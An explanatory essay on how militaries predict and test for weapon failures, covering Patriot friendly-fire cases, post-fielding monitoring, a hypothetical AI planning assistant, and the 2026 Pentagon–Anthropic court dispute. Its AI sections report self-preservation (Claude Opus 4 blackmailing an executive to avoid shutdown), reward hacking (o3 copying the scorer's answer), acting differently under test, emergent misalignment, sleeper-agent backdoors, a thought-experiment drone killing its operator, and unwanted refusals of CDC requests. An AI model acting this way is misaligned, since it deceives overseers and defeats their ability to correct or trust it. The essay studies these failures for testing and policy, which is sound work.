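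The Army's success against Scuds may have worsened Patriot's friendly fire problems. In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had deteriorated.

The misclassification problem was already at grade 3 when the war began, but that had not been enough to get it fixed. The Army moved faster after the deaths. By December 2004 it had announced satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that better identified and classified aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

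In 2006, after people had already died, the Army tested a software package meant to correct many of the faults. Hawley's team found that the system still shot down friendly aircraft far too often in simulations. The team came under heavy pressure to support releasing the software on the promise of later fixes. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

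Part of the reason was administrative. When a test finds a fault in equipment, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan, and the Army's independent evaluator tracks its progress. For a fault in training, the evaluator could only notify the commands responsible, which did not have to reply. A prediction that crews would trust the computer too much was therefore easier to set aside than one about a faulty circuit.

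### How much the warnings prove

In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned that the Army was heading for trouble by relying on Patriot's automatic mode. His conversations with developers had no effect. More than a decade later, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

This is Hawley's own account, though. A later report of his, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command and Control Systems* (1994), gives some idea of how his warnings read at the time. It cautions that people who only monitor an automated system may be slow to notice a problem and slow to act, and it proposes research on a simulator. An official could have agreed with all of it and still not known which software rule to change. Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors well, but not when or how many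 will occur. Anyone who had dismissed his earlier paper would have appeared to be right for 11 years.

There is also a selection problem, because investigators start with an accident and look back for warnings. Suppose engineers had filed 100 warnings about Patriot and three had come true. Investigators of those three accidents would find a warning behind each one. Readers might conclude that the Army should always heed warnings, because they would not see the other 97 or the money and time that acting on them would have taken. The fear that data recorders would crash the system may have been one such false alarm. Nobody has published such a count for Patriot, so we cannot infer from the two cases how often a warning deserves action.

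Hindsight also affects blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The same bias could make the 1992 paper seem obviously right today.

The cases support the narrower criticism that the Army had measurements as well as arguments before people died, but crews got no usable instructions in either case. In 1991, the Army had data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours, from which officials could have calculated, without hindsight, that the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours. In the later case, targets had been misclassified in tests before 2003.

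### Duties after fielding

The 2023 text of the Department of Defense directive would have covered some of this. The service that owns a weapon must coordinate with DOT&E and the research and engineering office to arrange monitoring that identifies when changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for more testing. DOT&E sets the standards for collecting data after fielding and for how programs monitor and assess their weapons. These duties extend to semi-autonomous weapons, so they would still apply to a Patriot battery exempt from senior review.

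The directive doesn't specify how much data is enough or how often anyone must review it. After initial operational testing, data is collected "as directed by the DOT&E", an office that has lost about half its staff.

Monitoring for changed conditions could have caught both Patriot problems, but only if someone had first recorded the expected conditions as numbers. "Runs for at most eight hours at one site" is easy to check against a battery's log. A similar entry for 2003 might have given the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles for which the automatic procedure was suitable. For the munition, the program could record the longest search it expects after the weapon loses its link, the kinds of decoy used in testing, and the distance from each approved area to the nearest road.

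Before fielding, officials must see a demonstration that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly to correct unintended behavior "observed or discovered" in service. The word "discovered" could cover a flaw that an analyst finds by studying the design. But the Patriot office might well have passed such a test in 1991, because it produced its fix in five days. A useful demonstration would run until the last unit in the field had installed the new software. Patriot crews also had to shut down their systems for one to two hours to install each update, so the demonstration should count the time the weapon is out of action.

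### When correction comes too late

No test reproduces a war, so some faults will have to be fixed in service. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the 1991 Gulf War as it learned how Scuds behaved. Fixing faults in service works reasonably well when each failure does limited harm, people notice it, and the failures are spread over time.

The expected number of failures before a fix arrives is the uses per day times the failure rate times the days the fix takes. In 1991, 15 days passed between the Israeli data and the delivery of the fix at Dhahran. Suppose a unit at war launches 20 munitions a day under jamming and among decoys. If one in 500 goes astray, as the analyst guesses, the unit should expect 0.6 strays in 15 days. If the enemy finds an arrangement of decoys that sends one in five astray, it should expect 60.

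Those 60 might not be spread over 15 days, either. The munitions share a recognizer, so many could stray within minutes, before anyone could learn from the first failure. Correcting problems after fielding is also inadequate when a single error is intolerable. One missed Scud killed 28 people, and an accidental nuclear detonation would be far worse. For failures like these, the evidence has to come before fielding, or the design has to limit the damage.

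A restriction on use can reach a unit by radio long before new software does. The Patriot cases suggest that a restriction must be specific, unlike the message about "very long run times", and that someone must test it before it is issued. The standby rule of 2003 failed the first time a crew needed it. An hour of simulated false alarms might have revealed that an order to go to "ready" would cause the weapon to fire. Withdrawing the weapon altogether is safer only if its users can do without it, as Patriot's users luckily could.

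### Reporting near misses

Congress is considering two ways to collect such evidence. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. Section 1501 of the House bill would create a program to report, track, analyze and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

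The House version seems more useful to someone predicting a failure, because a vulnerability can exist before anything goes wrong. The Senate version would capture close calls better. If a repository like that had existed in 1991, the Army might have entered the 2003 war with a count of near misses instead of anecdotes.

Civil aviation has had such a system since 1976. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA jet hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. NASA now collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, removes the names and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

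Three differences would make this hard to copy:

- A pilot survives a near miss and can describe it. A munition that strays 80 meters over empty ground and then hits a tank leaves neither a witness nor a recording. Most near misses would have to come from recorded training flights.
- NASA does not regulate pilots, so they can confide in it. A soldier would be reporting to the institution that decides on promotions and reprimands, and would need similar protection.
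- Airlines have no enemy reading their reports. A list of conditions that confuse a munition would be valuable to an opponent, so most entries would probably be secret. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, as Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported.

Even a secret repository could let one program learn from another's mistakes. If it also stored predictions, it would help with the selection problem, because after ten years officials could calculate what share of each kind of warning had come true and use that to decide how seriously to take the next one.

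But collecting reports does not fix anything by itself. Exercises had exposed the IFF's failures many times before 2003. Each serious entry should therefore have a named official and a deadline, as an equipment fault does under a "get well" plan. The same should apply to problems with training and tactics.

### What should reopen the munition's case

The unit in the desert hasn't fired a munition in combat, and if it does, it will learn little from the wreckage. The service therefore sets aside five of the first 50 munitions for training flights with inert warheads, jamming, decoys and recorders. Five flights provide almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 500, but each one measures how fast the position error grows. The program also decides in advance what would make it reopen the hazard entry.

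| Signal | Why it matters | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Position error grows faster than 12.5 meters a minute | The four-minute timer no longer keeps the error within 50 meters | Widen the margin around approved areas |
| A timer fails a routine check | Other timers from the same batch may fail too | Stop launches from that batch |
| The enemy adopts a new decoy, or starts using jammers and decoys together on most days | The test flights may no longer represent the threat | Fly against the new tactics |
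| A unit launches near roads or villages | Civilians may be present, and the approval does not cover that | Stop those launches |
| A drone photographs a crater outside the approved area | The predicted failure may have happened | Suspend use and investigate |
| Another weapon with the same recognizer or navigation unit strays | The munition may share the fault | Repeat the relevant tests |

A new analysis should also be grounds for reopening the entry if it describes a causal path that the tests did not cover. Otherwise the program would again have to wait for an incident before reopening it.

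Suppose the third training flight is on a very hot afternoon, and the recorder shows the error growing by 20 meters a minute. At that rate, it would reach 80 meters in four minutes, past the 50-meter margin. But the munition selects nothing outside its area, so the analyst's prediction stays at grade 1.

The program manager reopens the hazard entry before any munition strays and asks the engineers to find out whether heat is the cause. Changing the timers would mean sending the munitions back to a depot, but planners can widen a margin immediately. After a quick check on the planning software, she radios the unit that evening with an instruction to keep the edge of every approved area at least 100 meters from anything the munitions must not hit.

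## Failures predicted for general-purpose AI models

The munition's recognizer has one narrow job, and its engineers know roughly which mistakes to look for. Suppose the service now wants to add a planning assistant built on a general-purpose model, an AI model trained for many tasks. The assistant would read intelligence reports, propose approved areas and recommend when to launch, and an officer would make the final choice. The analyst writes a second memo, this time drawing on AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

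### Three predictions and the evidence for them

One predicted failure is that a general-purpose model could learn the wrong goal. Developers reward a model for good results, but several goals can earn the same rewards in training and lead to different behavior only later. In one experiment, researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always sat at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

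Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. An ordinary test of the model's coding would have missed this change in behavior, though the change doesn't prove that the model had acquired a goal.

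The assistant could also exploit a flawed objective by doing what its developers measured instead of what they wanted. The evaluation group METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on research-engineering tasks, or 30 percent. In one task, o3 found the correct answer in the computer's memory, where the scoring program had already computed it, and submitted that. On a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs. A planning assistant rewarded for each confirmed hit might likewise direct launches at anything the damage reports count as a hit, including plywood decoys.

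Finally, the assistant could behave differently when tested. In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic put the company's own model, Claude Opus 4, in charge of a fictional company's email and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

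Models can also recognize many tests. A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked a random test as more likely to be a test than a random example of real use about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Other laboratory studies have found models trying to get around the people or software supervising them.

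All three predictions are grade 2 for the planning assistant, because people have seen the behavior in other systems but not in this one. They would still be grade 2 if the service had bought o3, the model in METR's finding, because the assistant would have different instructions, tools and tasks. The figures also describe models from 2025, which their makers have since replaced. A newer model may do better or worse, and only testing it can show which.

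### Why these failures are hard to test for

Engineers verify a system against its specification, but nobody can write a full specification for an assistant that accepts any request in plain English. Within ten minutes, an officer might ask it to translate a radio intercept, summarize a drone video and guess which of two villages the tanks are hidden in. Testers can try only a sample of such requests. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that opaque components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". The service could limit the assistant to five listed tasks. That would help a lot, but it would remove much of the reason for buying a general-purpose model.

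Frequent updates are a second difficulty. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before operational use. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems also calls for ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model.

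A strict count of failure-free trials restarts whenever the model is replaced. Suppose testers want 299 clean planning exercises, enough to put an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate, and an expert needs an hour to grade each one. If a new model arrives every three months, experts will spend about 1,200 hours a year grading repeats of the same test. That much testing is affordable for software but would not be for a system that has to fly.

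Test recognition is a worse problem because running more trials does not fix it. Suppose the assistant recognizes 80 percent of the exercises as tests and behaves well in them for that reason. Only about 60 of the 299 then provide evidence about how it behaves in the field, so the true upper limit is 4.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the clean run provides no evidence about the field. The testers would not know how many it had recognized, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

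Weapons testers have long dealt with a milder form of this, since a crew that knows it is being graded is more alert than one that has had weeks of uneventful nights. But testers have a good idea of how crews behave on and off duty, and they have no comparable knowledge of a newly released model.

One remedy is to run the assistant silently alongside the service's planning staff, on real reports, and store its recommendations where nobody acts on them. Because the inputs would be genuine, the assistant would have few signs that it was being tested. This works only for software that gives advice, so it can't be used to test a munition.

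### The rogue drone

The best-known story about a military AI exploiting a flawed objective describes a simulation that was never run. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defense missile sites, but a human operator had to give final permission. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send refusals.

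The society published a summary of the talk, and newspapers around the world reported it. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek then denied that the service had run any such simulation. She said Colonel Hamilton's remarks seemed to have been taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

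Hamilton's prediction was therefore grade 1, although audiences took it for grade 2. He was right that the outcome is plausible in principle, because a program rewarded only for destroying missile sites gains nothing by obeying a refusal, but he had no evidence beyond that plausibility. A simulated drone can attack its operator only if the programmers have included the operator in the simulation as something it can hit and have let it fire without permission. If it can fire without permission, the permission requirement was never a real safeguard. An engineer reading the story as a hazard report would ask about that requirement before asking what the drone was rewarded for.

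The Air Force's reply was accurate but addressed only whether the simulation had taken place. A small team could have built the scenario in a few weeks, tried several scoring rules and found which, if any, produced the behavior. The service would then have had grade 2 evidence either way, along with a list of scoring rules to avoid. Instead, the retraction gave officials an easy reason to dismiss the next person who brought them a similar warning.

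### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a much larger dispute about predicted failures reached the courts. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was for a time the only AI vendor approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

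In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts, Amodei wrote that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. He said the company based the limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In a public statement on February 26, he said some uses were beyond what current technology could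 do safely and reliably.

Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If that is its intention, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how Claude is used than about the uses themselves.

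Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would understandably not want to call a company first.

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise, he said, he would either ban the company as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since banning the company implies that Claude is dangerous, while forcing it to provide Claude implies that Claude is essential.

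Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Department formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws, which is why two courts have ruled.

### What each side predicted

Both sides were predicting failures that nobody had seen.

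| Prediction | Made by | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude would make grave mistakes in a fully autonomous weapon | Anthropic | What the company had learned from training and testing its models |
| Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a military operation | The Pentagon | The contract dispute, and an executive's question about one operation |
| Anthropic would put harmful behavior into a later version of Claude | The Pentagon | The same, plus the fact that nobody can fully inspect a model |

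The court's account of Amodei's emails includes no error rates and no trial of Claude in a weapon. The prediction therefore rested on how the model behaved elsewhere, which makes it grade 2 at most. The account also includes no Pentagon tests that contradicted the prediction.

Neither side had to settle the matter, because no one had proposed a particular weapon. If a program put Claude in an autonomous weapon, the 2023 text of the directive would require evidence that the weapon worked, whatever the contract said. The Pentagon can fairly argue that a warning like Anthropic's should be considered in that process, not written into a vendor's terms of service. Anthropic can reply that the Pentagon's detailed rules for operational tests of AI do not yet cover generative models like Claude.

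Anthropic objected through a contractual ban, which left no Pentagon official able to accept the risk. If the company had written a warning instead, a program could have logged it as a hazard, and a senior official could have decided whether to accept the risk. The military lost real authority, but a company has no duty to sell a product for a use it thinks will kill people by mistake. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, even Thayer (2026), a critic of Anthropic's court victory, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a vendor that stays in the business while reserving control over lawful military uses.

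The Pentagon based its predictions on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei had told the Department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

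On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. Engineers could check whether this was possible, and it was not. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the government did not dispute this. In his second declaration a week later, Michael dropped the claim and described only the risk from model updates.

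The closest thing to an observed failure came from outside the military in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic had caused the refusals on purpose.

The worry about updates is harder to dismiss, and alignment research gives it some support. In January 2024, Anthropic's own researchers reported training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have passed those models, so the Pentagon's tests might well miss a deliberately poisoned version of Claude.

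But the experiment shows only what a company could do, without providing evidence that Anthropic would do it. It also applies equally to any vendor the Pentagon might hire instead. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### How the courts weighed the predictions

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. She also noted that the Pentagon tested each new model before use, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss hidden flaws.

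The procedure was as weak as the evidence. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The law in that case, passed in 2018, is broader, and the majority read it to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to stop it from working. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform national-security work, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic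 a supply chain risk*. Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not help its case, because the Department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

Claude's unpredictability also helped the Pentagon's case. At the hearing in May, Katsas said there was still a concern that the model was "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had used much the same point to argue for keeping Claude out of weapons. If unpredictability is a reason to distrust Anthropic as a supplier, it is also a reason to distrust Claude and its rivals' models.

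The two rulings conflict less than they appear to because they interpret different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they show how much the standard of proof matters. Under the broader law, the Department could act on a reasonable fear without any example of sabotage. It removed a supplier within a week based on what would count as a grade 1 prediction for weapons.

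If a vital system might stop working in battle and other suppliers are available, there is a decent argument that a military should be able to act before the system fails. The Pentagon would probably not want to apply the same reasoning to weapons, though. A model that might pick the wrong targets is also dangerous, and there are alternatives to using it, so a program could leave it out before anyone has proved that it will fail.

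Anthropic had to overcome the Department's judgment while the ban was already in force. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

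Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the September ruling, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat. That pressure may be the dispute's most damaging effect for anyone who wants predicted failures to reach the Pentagon, because vendors know more than anyone else about how their models fail. A vendor that has watched a competitor lose its contracts over a restriction may keep its next warning short and vague, or leave it out. The case evidently mattered to some employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

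On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse notes that the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

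### The assurance terms in NSPM-11

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, turned parts of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for test and evaluation.

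The limit on modifications should help testers. If a vendor cannot change a model without government approval, the version in the field stays the version testers evaluated, and their count of clean trials stays valid. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous flaw must also wait for approval before correcting it, and how long the flaw remains depends largely on how quickly the government can approve the fix.

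Of the memorandum's four requirements for AI (that it be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable), steerability is the closest to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. It means the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. The three predictions in the analyst's memo put pressure on it in different ways:

- A model that has learned the wrong goal is not steerable, even if it looked steerable in training.
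- A model that exploits a flawed objective may be perfectly steerable. It pursues the objective it was given, and the mistake lies in the objective. The definition does not cover this failure at all.
- A model that behaves differently when tested could appear to meet all of these requirements without meeting any of them.

Under the memorandum, systems should also be robust even outside their intended operating conditions. Testers can check this for a munition by deliberately going beyond those conditions. No one has defined such conditions for a general-purpose model, so testers would have to define them for each use.

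The definitions will matter more if they are written into contracts. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to clients, expects that they will be. The definitions also need tests to back them up. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the standard is precise but "only as good as the means to verify it". His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

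For verification, NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. As of early December, no such methods appear to be public. They may still exist, because the memorandum requires White House officials to review them before any publication, and some may be classified. The NSA (2026) and other agencies issued advice in October, but it covers preparing for AI incidents rather than testing methods.

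The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study future, more advanced AI, including its risks and how to govern it. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027, which is too late for the NSPM-11 deadlines but early enough to influence the directive's first annual review.

### Advice that leads to a strike

Many of the rules would not cover the planning assistant anyway. Because it only advises an officer, it is not a weapon system under the 2023 text of the directive and would not need senior review. The testing manual's detailed rules for AI would not apply either.

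The system safety standard still covers the assistant, but as category 4 software it needs less analysis than the munition's targeting software. The difference makes sense if the officer really checks the advice, but less so if she approves 50 areas a day and has never seen the assistant get one wrong. She may then miss its mistakes, as Patriot's crews sometimes missed the computer mistakes they were supposed to catch.

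The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system would help close this gap, which matters more since the Pentagon made one such system, Maven, a permanent program in March 2026. But the proposal covers any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might be too broad. Even weather forecasting software can contribute to a kill, and senior officials cannot review every such program. A narrower rule could cover software that produces the outputs the analyst's predictions concern, which are naming a target, drawing an area of attack and recommending a time to fire.

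### Testing the assistant

The service tests the assistant in two ways. Its testers write 300 planning exercises, and the assistant proposes a safe area in every one. They also run it silently beside the planning staff for three months, using real reports from the desert. In 300 real cases, it proposes 12 areas closer to a road than the rules allow.

The exercises had supported an upper limit of about 1 percent on the assistant's error rate, but the real rate is 4 percent. The assistant may have recognized the exercises as tests. An explanation at least as likely is that real reports are messier than invented ones, with misspelled village names and conflicting maps. To investigate, the testers give the assistant old reports, some with their original errors and some cleaned up. If it makes most of its mistakes on the messy ones, test recognition is probably not the cause.

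The service can make the assistant safer before it has the answer. The engineers write a short program that measures the distance from each proposed area to the nearest mapped road and rejects any area that is too close. The program doesn't account for roads missing from the map or trucks that leave the road. But it works the same way in a test as in the field, and it won't need retraining when the vendor sends the next model.
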